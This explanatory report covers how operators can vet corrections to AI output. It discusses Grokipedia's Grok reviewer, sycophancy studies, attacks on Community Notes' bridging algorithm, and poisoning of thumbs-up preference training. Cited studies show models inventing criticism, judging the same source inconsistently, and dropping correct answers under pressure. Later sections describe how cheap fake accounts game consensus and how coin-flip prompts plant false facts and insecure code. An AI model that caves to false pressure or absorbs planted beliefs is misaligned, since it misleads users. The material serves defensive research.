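Some of the hardest requests concern events that a model has made up. *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News*, by the New York Times reporter Charlie Savage, describes one such case in unusual detail. Savage found that his Grokipedia entry had his biography right but described criticism of him over episodes that had never occurred, based on articles that did not exist. He listed the errors in a blog post. A reader using the pseudonym Virginia Belmont, who had already submitted more than 100 edits to Grokipedia, then offered to see whether Grok would correct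 them.

Belmont first asked Grok to read the blog post, confirm that it was accurate and make any necessary corrections. Grok refused, objecting that she had not proposed a specific change to the text, that the subject of the article had written the post and might have a motive, and that no independent source confirmed the errors. The first objection was fair, and Belmont could easily meet it. But nobody could have met the third, because newspapers don't publish reports confirming that an article never existed.

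Savage found a way around this for one of the claims. Grokipedia stated that his article of 30 July 2020 had quoted selectively from a plea agreement, and that a National Review writer had criticised him for it on 4 August. But the plea agreement, that of former FBI lawyer Kevin Clinesmith, did not exist until 19 August. Belmont submitted a new request about this passage alone, with a link to the Justice Department's press release on the plea. This time Grok deleted the passage.

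Grok described the blog post as a self-published source from an interested party when it refused the first request, but called it "reliable as it originates from the subject of the article" when it accepted the second. Both times, it found no authoritative outside source that dealt directly with the alleged episode. It first counted this against Belmont, then counted the lack of contradicting sources in her favour. The second request had better evidence, which was a good reason to change the decision. But the opposite judgements of the same post suggest that an operator shouldn't take a model's written reasons as proof that it applies consistent standards.

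Savage submitted further requests himself and eventually got Grok to correct or delete most of the false claims. He was lucky that one of them contained an impossible date. If Grok had dated the invented article to late September, after the plea, the press release could not have shown that the claim was false.

Savage should not have had to disprove the claim, just as a person should not have to disprove an invented crime. Grok could have searched both publications' websites for the two articles and deleted the claim when it found neither. PolitiFact reviewed Grokipedia articles and found that the text they added to Wikipedia's version had no references, had citations that didn't support it, or made misleading or opinionated claims. Checking sources should make unsupported statements fairly easy to identify.

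Attackers can also exploit a policy of deleting statements whose sources are missing. If a newspaper moves or deletes its report of a fraud conviction, the convicted man can point to the dead link and ask for the statement to be deleted. When a source is missing, the reviewer should therefore look elsewhere, for example in web archives and court records, and delete the statement only if that search fails too.

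### Models that give way when users insist

Savage and Belmont were honest, but a liar can also keep trying. Grok's explanations help both honest people and attackers improve their requests. If each decision takes three minutes, an attacker could rewrite a refused request many times in an afternoon.

A report published by UNESCO and University College London in November 2026 suggests that models often give in much sooner. The researchers took climate questions that 15 models had answered correctly and challenged the answers, first with simple disagreement, then with claims of expertise, and finally with fabricated evidence. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) reports that every model gave way, and that about eight in ten of the changes to answers came at the first disagreement. Heath's *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (2026) reports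 that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. Some models eventually agreed that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

The later stages tested only the answers that had survived the earlier ones, because once a model had abandoned an answer, there was nothing left to challenge. We therefore can't conclude that the fabricated evidence had little effect.

These results apply only partly to a reviewer. In the experiment, a model defended its own answer against a user who kept disagreeing. A reviewer usually decides on one written request, and if the requester tries again, the model may start afresh, without the pressure that builds up in a conversation. The challenges in the experiment were also all wrong, so a model that never changed its answer would have had a perfect result, but as a reviewer it would reject every true correction. However, claims of expertise and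 fabricated evidence can arrive through a correction form as easily as in a chat.

Another result from the same report may be more relevant. The researchers asked models whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a scientific claim, which is very close to what a reviewer does. Even with no one pressuring them, the strongest models were right only 71% to 77% of the time, compared with 88% to 96% on textbook questions. The error rate for ordinary corrections may be lower, since checking a birth date against a register should be easier than interpreting climate research. But this accuracy is too low to let a model decide disputed scientific or medical claims alone.

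The language of a request may matter too. Global Issues reports that models averaged 88.6% when answering questions in English, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili. These tests did not involve reviewing corrections, but an operator that measures its reviewer only in English could easily miss a weakness in another language. The project covered up to 33 models and nine datasets (Das, 2026, *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*), but only one field, in which the scientific consensus is unusually well documented.

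An operator can remove some of the pressure before the request reaches the model by rewriting "I am a professor of literature and this is the fourth time I've told you that she was born in 1968" as a neutral question about which of two dates is correct. Passing on a title or job that nobody has verified would also be unwise, because Claude Sonnet 5 readily deferred to credible sources in the experiments by Shapira and colleagues. Neutral wording should help for the same reason, but this is an inference from tests of conversations, so the operator would need to try it on real requests.

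### Searching for independent sources

A reviewer should run its own search before it reads the requester's sources, using search terms that don't assume the answer. Searching for the novelist's name and "date of birth" can bring up pages with either date, while searching for her name and "14 March 1968" will mostly bring up pages with the date she claims. The requester's links are still useful as leads, as Belmont's link to the Justice Department's press release was.

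The reviewer also has to work out where each source got its information, because ten pages that copied one another amount to one source. For example, *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) found that 56% of Grokipedia's articles at launch carried a notice that the text was adapted from Wikipedia. The article on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in India had no such notice, but its first sentence contained the same typing error as Wikipedia's, "Commissioned on 1996". A reviewer that found the same date in both encyclopedias might mistake one source for two.

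AI systems can make this copying circular. In a March 2026 analysis cited by DiResta and Robertson, the marketing software company Ahrefs found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI systems' answers, most often those of ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. If Grok accepts a false edit, a chatbot may repeat it, and someone may copy the chatbot's answer onto a website. The next reviewer may then find that website and treat it as independent support.

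Models don't always choose good sources when they search. Triedman and Mantzarlis compared nearly all of Grokipedia's launch articles with their Wikipedia counterparts. About 5.5% of Grokipedia's articles cited at least one website that Wikipedia's editors had blacklisted, while 0.6% of Wikipedia's did. The blacklist reflects those editors' judgement and covers only 880 sites, so the researchers also used reliability scores built from expert ratings. By those scores, very low-quality sites made up only 0.03% of Grokipedia's citations, but that was three times their share on Wikipedia. These figures describe how Grok wrote articles, so they are only indirect evidence of which sources it relies on when it reviews an edit.

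Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found a similar problem in chatbots. It asked whether Prince William had challenged Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, over the city's priorities. One of Google's Gemini models correctly replied that there were no such reports. But it falsely added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and linked to fake news articles as evidence. The model found these articles through its own search, without a dishonest requester supplying them.

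Independent search works best against an attacker who controls only the links in the request. It works less well when someone has already published the false claim online, as Thomas Germain did with his invented hot-dog championship, because a reviewer that searched for the championship might find his page and accept it.

The operator can screen out most newly created pages by requiring at least one source that existed before the dispute began and whose publisher has no stake in the outcome. This rule would also delay corrections about recent events and about people the press has never covered, so the reviewer needs other ways to check those, such as contacting the institution concerned.

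### Checking a database of facts

A structured database stores facts in fixed fields, such as a person's name, date of birth and employer. A reviewer can compare the request with the relevant field without interpreting an article. Triedman and Mantzarlis used Wikidata, a public database connected to Wikipedia, to list the current members of the US Congress and the British House of Commons and their parties. A reviewer could use the same data to check a requester's claim that a politician has changed parties.

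Databases have two advantages over web pages. They usually give each person a separate identifier, so a reviewer is less likely to confuse the journalist Bill Adair with the baseball player Bill Adair. A complete list can also show that a claim is false by omission. If an AI system claims that someone sits in parliament and she isn't on the official list of members, the claim is false, and the reviewer doesn't need to find an article denying it. Savage had no such list to point to, although a newspaper's full archive would have been nearly such a list.

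Reviewers can't use an incomplete database this way. Most people have no entry in Wikidata, and a missing entry for an award doesn't show that nobody won it. Records also go out of date, so the reviewer should check when the field last changed. Anyone can edit Wikidata, so an attacker might change the birth date there before submitting the correction.

Official registers are harder to alter, but they record only a narrow set of facts. A reviewer could have used a company register to confirm the name of the oil storage firm that ProPublica investigated, but not to check its supposed workforce. If a request contains several claims, the reviewer should accept only those that the register confirms and research the rest separately.

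The argument for databases rests mainly on these practical advantages. None of the Grokipedia studies compared a reviewer's decisions with and without a database. An operator could run that comparison by giving both versions of its reviewer the same true and false requests. The requests should include some about people and subjects that the database doesn't cover.

### Sending serious cases to people

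A person should decide whether to make a requested change if a mistake would do serious harm, as with accusations of crime, reports of someone's death, medical advice, and election dates and rules. A person should also decide on requests about the operator and its owners. Grok's false suggestion about Musk and the Epstein files concerned the encyclopedia's creator, so even a careful reviewer employed by his company would have had a conflict of interest. Alexios Mantzarlis, who studies online safety at Cornell Tech, told CJR that Grok alone was "not obviously something that I would trust with any type of fact-checking".

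The operator should choose which cases to send on by topic, not only by whether the model is unsure. Attackers will try to make their requests look simple, and a model fooled by a forged document may be very confident. Wikipedia takes a related precaution by restricting who can edit certain contested pages.

Human review would probably be a modest expense for a company that runs its own chatbot and an encyclopedia with over six million articles. DiResta and Robertson's data contain about 95,000 suggestions from people, nearly all made in the six months before the halt. At ten minutes each, checking all of them would have taken about 15 full-time staff. Ten minutes is too short for a case like Savage's, and the data don't cover every page on the site. But if a tenth of the requests were serious and each of those took an hour, checking them would take about nine people.

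There is little direct evidence on how much better people would do. Adair found no errors in his 700-word Wikipedia biography, which volunteers maintain, and 32 in his 5,600-word Grokipedia article. This comparison covers only one subject, and the difference could come from the writing as much as from the checking. Many editors had also worked on the Wikipedia article over several years, which one employee working through a queue can't match.

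People can also defer to the model they are supposed to check. Hadad and colleagues cite earlier research showing that fluent text from a language model can make people more confident that it is accurate. Grok's two verdicts on Savage's blog post both sounded reasonable, although they contradicted each other. The operator should therefore show the reviewer the request and the sources, and reveal the model's recommendation only after the reviewer has written down a decision. If the reviewer and the model disagree, a second person can look at the case before the change goes live.

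## Deciding by agreement among many raters

An operator could show each proposed correction to many users, collect their ratings, and apply the corrections that get enough support, rather than relying on one model or one employee to review them. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as enough support.

### Why a majority vote fails

Suppose 40 honest people rate a false correction and 10 of them call it helpful. If a simple majority decides, an attacker with 21 accounts can get the correction accepted, because 31 of the 61 ratings will be favourable. If the operator requires 84% support instead, the attacker needs 148 accounts. But a higher threshold also makes true corrections easier to block. If 36 of 40 honest raters support a true correction, three hostile accounts can block it by lowering its support from 90% to just under 84%.

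In Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on X, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) reports that until 28 February 2022, a note counted as helpful if at least 84% of its raters said so. Even without fake accounts, this rule favoured whichever political side had more raters, because contributors tended to approve their allies' notes and reject their opponents'.

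Limits on accounts make cheating harder, but theory suggests that they can't end it. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) explains that Douceur showed that, under realistic assumptions, one party can pose as many unless a central authority vouches for identities. Cheng and Friedman proved that no "symmetric" reputation system, meaning one that gives no account special standing, is immune to this trick. The method that X adopted in 2022 also judges accounts only by their ratings, so it can make an attack harder but probably can't rule one out.

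### How Community Notes decides

Under the new method, called bridging, a note needs support from people who usually disagree with each other. The algorithm counts a helpful rating as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0, and tries to predict every rating with one formula:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater's position × note's position)

In symbols, this is μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ. The overall mean, μ, reflects how generous raters are in general, and the rater term, iᵤ, reflects how generous this rater is. The positions, fᵤ and fₙ, are numbers on a single scale. If the rater and the note are on the same side of zero, the product of their positions is positive, which raises the predicted rating. The algorithm infers the positions from past ratings, without being given anyone's politics, but in practice negative numbers correspond closely to left-leaning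 raters and positive ones to right-leaning raters.

The note term, iₙ, measures the support left after the formula accounts for generous raters and political sympathy, and X uses it to decide whether to accept the note. The algorithm chooses all these numbers together to bring its predictions close to the actual ratings, but it also penalises large values. The penalty is five times as heavy on the mean, rater and note terms as on positions, so when shared politics could explain a note's popularity, the algorithm favours that explanation over a high note term.

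*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that the threshold for the note term is still 0.40 in the core version of the algorithm. The note's position must also be within 0.5 of zero. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that a note also needs at least four helpful ratings from each side of the scale. Since late 2025, X has also used a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings.

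According to its documentation from March 2025, X waits at least 30 minutes before showing a note that has passed, and up to 180 minutes more if another model predicts that the note will lose its helpful status. The status can keep changing for two weeks after the note is written.

### Two camps and two notes

In a hypothetical example, 90 raters at position −1 and 10 raters at position +1 all rate the same two notes. To keep the arithmetic simple, the overall mean is 0.2, every rater term is zero, and the penalties are left out.

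The large camp rates one note helpful and the small camp rates it unhelpful. To predict these ratings exactly, the algorithm needs 0.2 + iₙ − fₙ = 1 for the large camp and 0.2 + iₙ + fₙ = 0 for the small one. The solution is a note term iₙ of 0.3 and a note position fₙ of −0.5. The note fails, although 90% of raters found it helpful and it would have passed under the old rule. Another 900 supporters from the large camp would leave the note term at 0.3, because the algorithm already predicts that camp's ratings exactly.

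Both camps rate the other note helpful, so both equations must equal 1. The position is then 0 and the note term is 0.8, so the note passes easily. Penalties as heavy as X's lower the two note terms to about 0.26 and 0.64, which doesn't change either decision.

The penalties matter more when a note has few ratings. Laprevotte calculates that they work like nine extra ratings that pull the note term towards zero. A note whose ratings average 0.5 above what the formula would otherwise predict for those raters needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40. He examined about 530,000 notes that had passed the core algorithm's other main tests but had not reached 0.40. A third of them had good enough ratings but too few.

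### Accuracy, delay and the share of notes shown

The best-known figure on accuracy comes from a 2024 study that found 97% of the notes it examined about COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate (cited in Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*). This is encouraging, but the subject has plenty of authoritative sources. There is less evidence that bridging picks better notes than majority voting did. Bertani and colleagues had ten independent evaluators judge 160 notes, half from before the switch to bridging and half from after. The later notes scored higher on average, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

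Bertani and colleagues found that raters split less cleanly into two opposing groups after the switch, even though they rated each other more negatively. The platform changed in other ways during the same months, so the new rule may not be the cause.

The method's main drawback is that it leaves most notes unpublished, and many of those are probably true. Laprevotte studied 857,256 notes written on X between November 2025 and August 2026, of which X published 91,670, or about 11%. Meta reports publishing 6% under a similar system. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) found that 30.2% of displayed notes later disappeared. Once a note became visible, people who usually disagreed with its writer gave it more negative ratings.

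Notes also arrive late. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that notes published up to January 2025 appeared an average of 26 hours after the post. The research group ISD told Meta's Oversight Board that it had found a median delay of more than 15 hours (*Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board*, 2025). But half of a post's reposts typically come within about six hours.

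Disagreement can block a note even when the facts are easy to check. During the 2026 mayoral race in Los Angeles, a rumour spread on X that the candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 votes. Contributors wrote fifty notes to debunk it, but none appeared, as DiResta recounts in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*. The pattern seems to be general, as *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) cites research showing that accurate notes on more polarising subjects are less likely to be published.

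### How many accounts an attacker needs

Laprevotte simulated attacks on 10,000 notes awaiting approval and 10,000 that the core algorithm had published. Each hostile account added one rating. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Goal | Type of account | 1 account | Up to 5 | Up to 10 | Up to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a waiting note | New | 0.1% | 2.1% | 32.1% | 69.5% |
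| Publish a waiting note | Established | 0.2% | 4.0% | 18.3% | 66.5% |
| Remove a published note | New | 13.6% | 48.4% | 69.1% | 84.9% |
| Remove a published note | Established | 24.4% | 66.4% | 82.9% | 92.6% |

Removing a note is much easier than publishing one, as in the example with the 84% rule. Many published notes only just passed. Their median note term was 0.416 in Laprevotte's reconstruction of the algorithm, so a small drop is often enough to remove one.

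To get a note published, an attacker has to imitate agreement between raters who usually disagree. Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes, showed how an attacker could do this. The attacker's accounts first rate other notes in ways that place them on different sides of the scale, then all support the same target. In a simulation, 100 accounts that each rated 100 notes covered most of the range of real raters. With accounts like these, fewer than ten extra ratings per note could get 27.2% of the recent notes below the threshold published. The figure was 7.0% for notes with below-median scores and zero for notes that raters had clearly rejected. The estimated cost was about $30 per note, nearly all of it for phone numbers to verify the accounts.

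Selvam and colleagues also found a mathematical flaw that can let an unhelpful rating raise a note's score. This can happen when the note's supporters are all close together on one side and the rating comes from someone further out on the same side. The score rises because the rating lowers the algorithm's estimate of how partisan the note's appeal is.

Both simulations tested the core algorithm without X's other safeguards. X looks for accounts that keep rating the same notes together, and it recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. After the work by Selvam and colleagues, it also began comparing each note's score with one based only on ratings it requested from contributors, and it doesn't publish the note if the two differ too much.

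Choosing the raters at random is probably the strongest of these defences, because attackers can no longer have all their accounts rate the same note. If an attacker controls 1,000 of 100,000 eligible accounts, all 1,000 can rate a note when voting is open. If the operator instead picks 20 raters at random, the chance that three or more belong to the attacker is about one in a thousand.

An attacker who wants to suppress a whole category of notes needs many more accounts. Truong and colleagues simulated raters who voted down every helpful note with a particular political slant. When these raters made up about 20% of all raters, none of the targeted notes got published, and the other notes were unaffected. In more polarised populations, as few as 5% were enough to suppress nine in ten targeted notes. These results depend on assumptions about the way honest people rate notes, which nobody can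 check directly.

Real campaigns have been cruder. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote down a note on one of its owner's X posts. The note lost its helpful status after about a day. The Tow Center found at least twenty similar appeals by that channel and one other. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes five accounts that worked together to hide fact-checks, with mixed success.

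Making notes harder to suppress can make false ones easier to promote, which could be a bad trade for a correction channel. Laprevotte proposes an additional rule that would publish a note if its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of five notes already published. With this rule, a single established account trying to remove a note in his tests succeeded 5.6% of the time, down from 24.4%. But five such accounts trying to publish a note succeeded 17.7% of the time, up from 4.0%.

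### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose notes, but only people rate them. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) describes this arrangement. AI accounts wrote 7.4% of all notes between September 2025 and March 2026, according to R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026). Miller and colleagues report that by June 2026, one AI writer run by the Community Notes team was producing 41% of proposed notes and 52% of the notes X showed publicly.

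Raters seem to like AI-written notes. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written about the same posts. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored 0.21 on average and the human ones 0.18. Raters on the left, centre and right all tended to prefer the AI notes, though the advantage was smallest on the right. Their comments suggest they found the AI notes more neutral and better sourced.

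These measures show whether raters approved of a note, not whether it was true. The team's AI writer uses a version of Grok trained on notes that people found helpful. This training may teach it to use good sources, but could also teach it to avoid true statements that one camp dislikes. The writer also deletes its own notes when they seem unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves volunteers' time, but a few hostile accounts that rate early might get an accurate note deleted before most people see it.

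AI writers also depend on human raters, whose numbers may be shrinking. Requests for notes, active contributors, new notes and ratings all fell in the three months after Grok became available on X, according to research by Zhou and Hou that Indicator describes. If there are so many AI notes that each gets fewer human ratings, a small group of attackers will have more influence.

### How Wikipedia handles edits

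On Wikipedia, by contrast, most edits go live immediately, and any other editor can undo them. This avoids delaying true edits until many people approve them, but false edits may be visible for a while.

Wikipedia editors can protect a disputed page so that new accounts can't change it or, in severe cases, so that only administrators can. A milder option holds edits by new and unregistered users for review and shows readers the last accepted version until then. Wikipedia's pending changes page recommends this for articles that have a burst of disruption but otherwise change rarely. Held edits pile up on busy pages. Wikipedia's pending changes caveats page warned in 2024 that search engines received the newest version whether or not anyone had approved it. An operator that holds corrections for review should check that its own systems don't read the unapproved text.

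Software catches much of the obvious vandalism on Wikipedia. A program called ClueBot NG scores new edits and automatically undoes the worst ones, often within seconds. It broke down four times in the first half of 2011, and the researchers Geiger and Halfaker found that bad edits stayed up almost twice as long during those outages. People eventually undid most of the edits the program would have caught.

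Such programs recognise insults and deleted paragraphs much more easily than plausible lies. If someone changes the novelist's birth year from 1968 to 1971, the edit looks like thousands of honest ones, and only an editor who verifies it against the source will notice. On an obscure page, nobody may check the source for years. Wikipedia's approach suits an operator that has people watching changes and can reverse them quickly, but it would be reckless for changes to a model's weights.

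### When agreement is a poor test of truth

Bridging measures whether people with different politics approve of a statement, which is a reasonable stand-in for truth only if some of them know the facts or will look them up. If a little-known novelist corrects her date of birth, hardly any raters will know the right date. Her correction might never get enough ratings, and if it did, the raters would probably be judging how convincing it looked. Specialist facts, such as the safe dose of a rare drug, have the same problem, because a panel balanced between left and right could include no one who knows the answer.

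Raters who usually disagree can share a false belief. People across the political spectrum believe that we use only a tenth of our brains, so a false correction supporting that belief could win wide support. Raters with different politics can also share an interest. A company's employees include people from both left and right, so if they all supported a false claim about its product, the algorithm could count their support as agreement between opponents. Community Notes probably wouldn't detect this, because it places raters on only one scale.

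Evidence should decide facts like these, whatever the raters think. A birth register settles the novelist's date of birth, and an official count settles a candidate's vote total. For specialist questions, the operator could choose a few qualified reviewers at random from a larger pool and ask them to declare any interests. Agreement among opponents is more useful for questions that no document can answer, such as whether a summary of a political dispute is fair. The operator could also send a correction to human reviewers when the camps split over it.

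### Use by AI operators

It isn't clear that any AI operator uses this method to decide corrections to a chatbot's answers. Grokipedia uses a single model as its reviewer, even though the company behind it also runs Community Notes. The closest example is X's Collaborative Notes, introduced in February 2026. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes how Grok drafts a note on a flagged post and revises it in response to contributors' ratings and written suggestions. These contributors are correcting a model's text, but the text is a public note that many of them can see and rate.

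A chatbot gives most of its answers to one person at a time, so few errors would attract enough raters. The operator would also need a history for each rater. Community Notes ignores ratings from people who have rated fewer than ten notes, which would exclude Grokipedia's many one-time contributors. A company that strips user IDs from votes to protect privacy, as Anthropic does, can't tell which raters usually disagree.

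## Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes

Unlike a Community Note, a thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer contains no claim that raters can check. It records only that the user liked the answer, which may have been because it was correct, because it was short or because it agreed with them. If someone votes down an answer that gives 1971 as the novelist's birth year, the vote doesn't include the right year or show that the year was the problem.

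An operator therefore can't fact-check a vote as it would a correction request. Its safeguards instead have to control which votes it uses, how many it takes from each person and what those votes can change.

### How votes change the weights

Preference tuning compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before the training began. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model in training gives response y to prompt x, and let π_ref(y|x) be the same probability for the frozen copy. Two common methods, KTO and DPO, both use the logarithm of the ratio between them:

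r(x,y) = log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

At the start of training, r is zero for every response. It rises to about 0.69 if training doubles a response's probability and falls to about −0.69 if training halves it.

KTO is short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues introduced in *KTO* (2024). It needs only a label of good or bad for each response, so it suits vote buttons well. Training tries to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible on average, and for one vote the loss is:

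loss = 1 − σ(f × β × [r(x,y) − z₀])

f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β, often 0.1, sets how quickly the loss levels off as r moves away from z₀. The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the responses the model in training would now give to the prompt, so it measures how far the model has drifted from the frozen copy. In the full formula, the operator can also give upvotes and downvotes different weights, but both are 1 here.

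Suppose β is 0.1 and a user has upvoted a response. Before training, r and z₀ are both zero, so the loss is 0.5. If training doubles the probability of that response and z₀ stays at zero, the loss falls to about 0.483. If the user had downvoted the response, the same doubling would raise the loss to about 0.517, so training would push the probability down.

The reference point, z₀, discourages crude solutions. If training makes an upvoted response more likely by shifting the whole model, z₀ rises too and the loss barely falls. According to Ethayarajh and colleagues, this forces the model to learn exactly what makes a response desirable.

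DPO, or Direct Preference Optimization, comes from a paper of that name, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023). It uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, a preferred one, y_w, and a rejected one, y_l:

loss = −log σ(β × [r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)])

Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and changes the model most on pairs it currently ranks in the wrong order. A single thumbs-up rates only one response, so the operator has to collect two responses to the same prompt, for example by showing them side by side.

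Neither formula has a term for whether the response is true. Votes are also a weak way to make true corrections. Suppose the model gives the novelist's birth year as 1971 in 99% of its answers and as 1968 in 1%, and 60% of users' comparisons favour 1968. A theorem by Ethayarajh and colleagues implies that fully trained DPO, with β at 0.1, multiplies the odds of 1968 by (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58, so the model would still answer 1971 about 63% of the time. A KTO update, by contrast, moves the model towards the majority's answer when upvotes and downvotes have equal weight.

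### Why the false answer has to come up only some of the time

An ordinary user can choose the prompt and the vote, but the model writes the response. To plant a falsehood, the user must therefore get the model to state it before they can upvote it. If the model already states it every time in reply to a certain prompt, an upvote there has almost no effect, because the probability of that response is already close to 100%.

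An attacker gains most from a prompt that the model answers falsely about half the time. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses and the false one has probability p. When the false response appears and the attacker upvotes it, the update raises the model's score for that response in proportion to 1 − p. The false response appears in a fraction p of attempts, so the average increase per attempt is proportional to p × (1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.09 when it is 10%, and about 0.01 when it is 1% or 99%. An attacker who can get the model to give the false response half the time therefore gains about 25 times as much per attempt as one who gets it once in a hundred attempts.

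Hillel and colleagues give a similar explanation, but they also say that their attack works by choosing prompts where r is near zero. A near-zero r can't distinguish these prompts from others, because r is zero for every response when training starts.

### The wag experiment

Hillel and colleagues tested the idea with an invented animal called a wag. The attacker tells the model to flip a coin and reply with one of two sentences. One describes the wag as an animal from the African jungle that likes eating apples, and the other says it is not a recognised species. When the model gives the first sentence, the attacker clicks thumbs-up. In a second version, the prompt ends with "What is a wag?", so it is closer to what other people might ask later.

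Models follow this instruction reasonably well. GPT-5 gave the false sentence 43% of the time, and a Qwen model with seven billion weights gave it about 47% of the time. Zephyr, the model of the same size used in the main experiments, gave it 68% of the time, sometimes with extra text around it. The researchers used GPT-5 only for this check and did not train it on votes.

The standard training set had 2,000 examples: 200 were poisoned, and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. After training, the researchers asked about the planted claims without any coin flip. Some questions offered a choice between the false answer and an honest one. Others were open-ended, and GPT-4o judged the answers. The researchers also planted false financial news, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index, and a habit of writing insecure code that skips checking a website's security certificate.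 The percentages below are attack success rates.

| Planted material | Method | Poisoned examples | Multiple choice | Open answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wag, coin flip only | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 51%, up from 5% | No effect at this volume |
| Wag, coin flip and question | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 65%, up from 5% | No effect at this volume |
| False financial news | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 80.7%, up from 34% | No effect at this volume |
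| False financial news | KTO | 100 with 10,000 clean ones | 73% | – |
| Insecure code | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 53% | 60% |
| False claims, larger test | KTO | 5,000 of 10,000 | – | 16% |
| Wag | DPO | 200 of 2,000 | 11% | 5% |

The multiple-choice results are large, and the model's general abilities were not noticeably damaged. Its scores on a short test of general knowledge stayed about the same, so an operator who checked only such scores before releasing an update would have no reason to suspect anything.

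The attack would also take little effort. An attacker would need 200 to 400 prompts to produce 200 poisoned examples, depending on whether they also vote down the honest sentence. At one prompt a minute, that is less than a day's work.

But 51% is about what random picking would produce, since there were only two choices. The training clearly weakened Zephyr's tendency to reject the wag, since the rate started at 5%, but it may have left the model with no preference either way. The 65% and 80.7% results are better evidence that the model had come to favour the false claim.

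The results for open answers, which are closer to how people use a chatbot, are much weaker. For the wag and the financial news, the model went back to its original answers at every training set size (1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 examples) and every share of poisoned examples (10%, 30% or 40%), so even 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 were not enough. False claims appeared in 16% of open answers only when half of a 10,000-example training set was poisoned, in an experiment the researchers call preliminary. Producing those 5,000 poisoned examples by hand would take roughly two to four weeks of full-time work at the same pace.

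Part of the gap could come from the training itself, because the two kinds of test used differently trained models. For the open questions, the researchers used a learning rate one-fifth as high, so each update changed the weights less, and went through the data three times instead of once to keep the model from collapsing.

The wording of the prompts may matter too. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) discusses inoculation prompting, in which developers explicitly request a bad behaviour in the training prompts so that the model associates the behaviour with the request and is less likely to show it without the request. A coin-flip prompt also asks explicitly for the false sentence, so the model may partly learn to favour that sentence when someone mentions coins, without learning much about wags.

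This is a guess, but it fits another of the wag results. When the researchers put the false answer directly after the plain question, which an ordinary user can't do, the model repeated the falsehood in 93% of open answers. Preference tuning can teach a model false facts, but the coin flip seems an inefficient way to do it.

Insecure code was the exception, appearing in 60% of open answers with only 200 poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than accept a new concept it would normally reject. Zephyr had presumably seen plenty of code that skips certificate checks. If they are right, a common misconception, or a wrong birth year that already appears on many web pages, might be easier to reinforce than the wag was to plant, though they did not test such cases.

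The DPO results were also much weaker. Hillel and colleagues call them comparable to the KTO results, but the multiple-choice figure is 11% for DPO, compared with 51% or 65% for KTO. It's unclear from their wording whether 11% is the final rate or the increase, but the gap is large either way. The experiment suggests that the weakness isn't unique to KTO, but it isn't evidence that every method of preference tuning is equally vulnerable.

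Finally, the researchers simulated the votes with a script that assembled the training examples and assigned the labels, so nobody had to get hundreds of votes past a real service's checks. The researchers did not test any commercial training pipeline, and they acknowledge that companies may have safeguards outsiders can't evaluate.

### Earlier work on poisoned preferences

Hillel and colleagues note that earlier attacks on preference data typically gave the attacker more access, with control of both the prompt and the model's response. Many also planted a trigger, so the model misbehaved only when a particular word or phrase appeared. In 2023, for example, Rando and Tramèr poisoned the data for a reward model, a separate model that learns to predict people's ratings and then guides the training of the main one.

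A related attack flips labels already in the data, so that the better response in a pair is marked as the worse one. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), the attacker can only change labels in a fixed set of comparisons, not add comparisons. A contractor with access to the files could do this, but a user with a vote button can't change anyone else's votes, though they can add as many new prompts as the service allows.

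### The number of poisoned examples and their share

The experiments on financial news suggest that honest votes would not cancel out a few hundred dishonest ones, even at a company that collects millions of votes. When the poisoned share fell from 10% to about 1%, with 100 poisoned examples mixed into 10,000 clean ones, the attack success rate fell only from 80.7% to 73%. Hillel and colleagues explain that the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary feedback is about other subjects and does little to counteract them.

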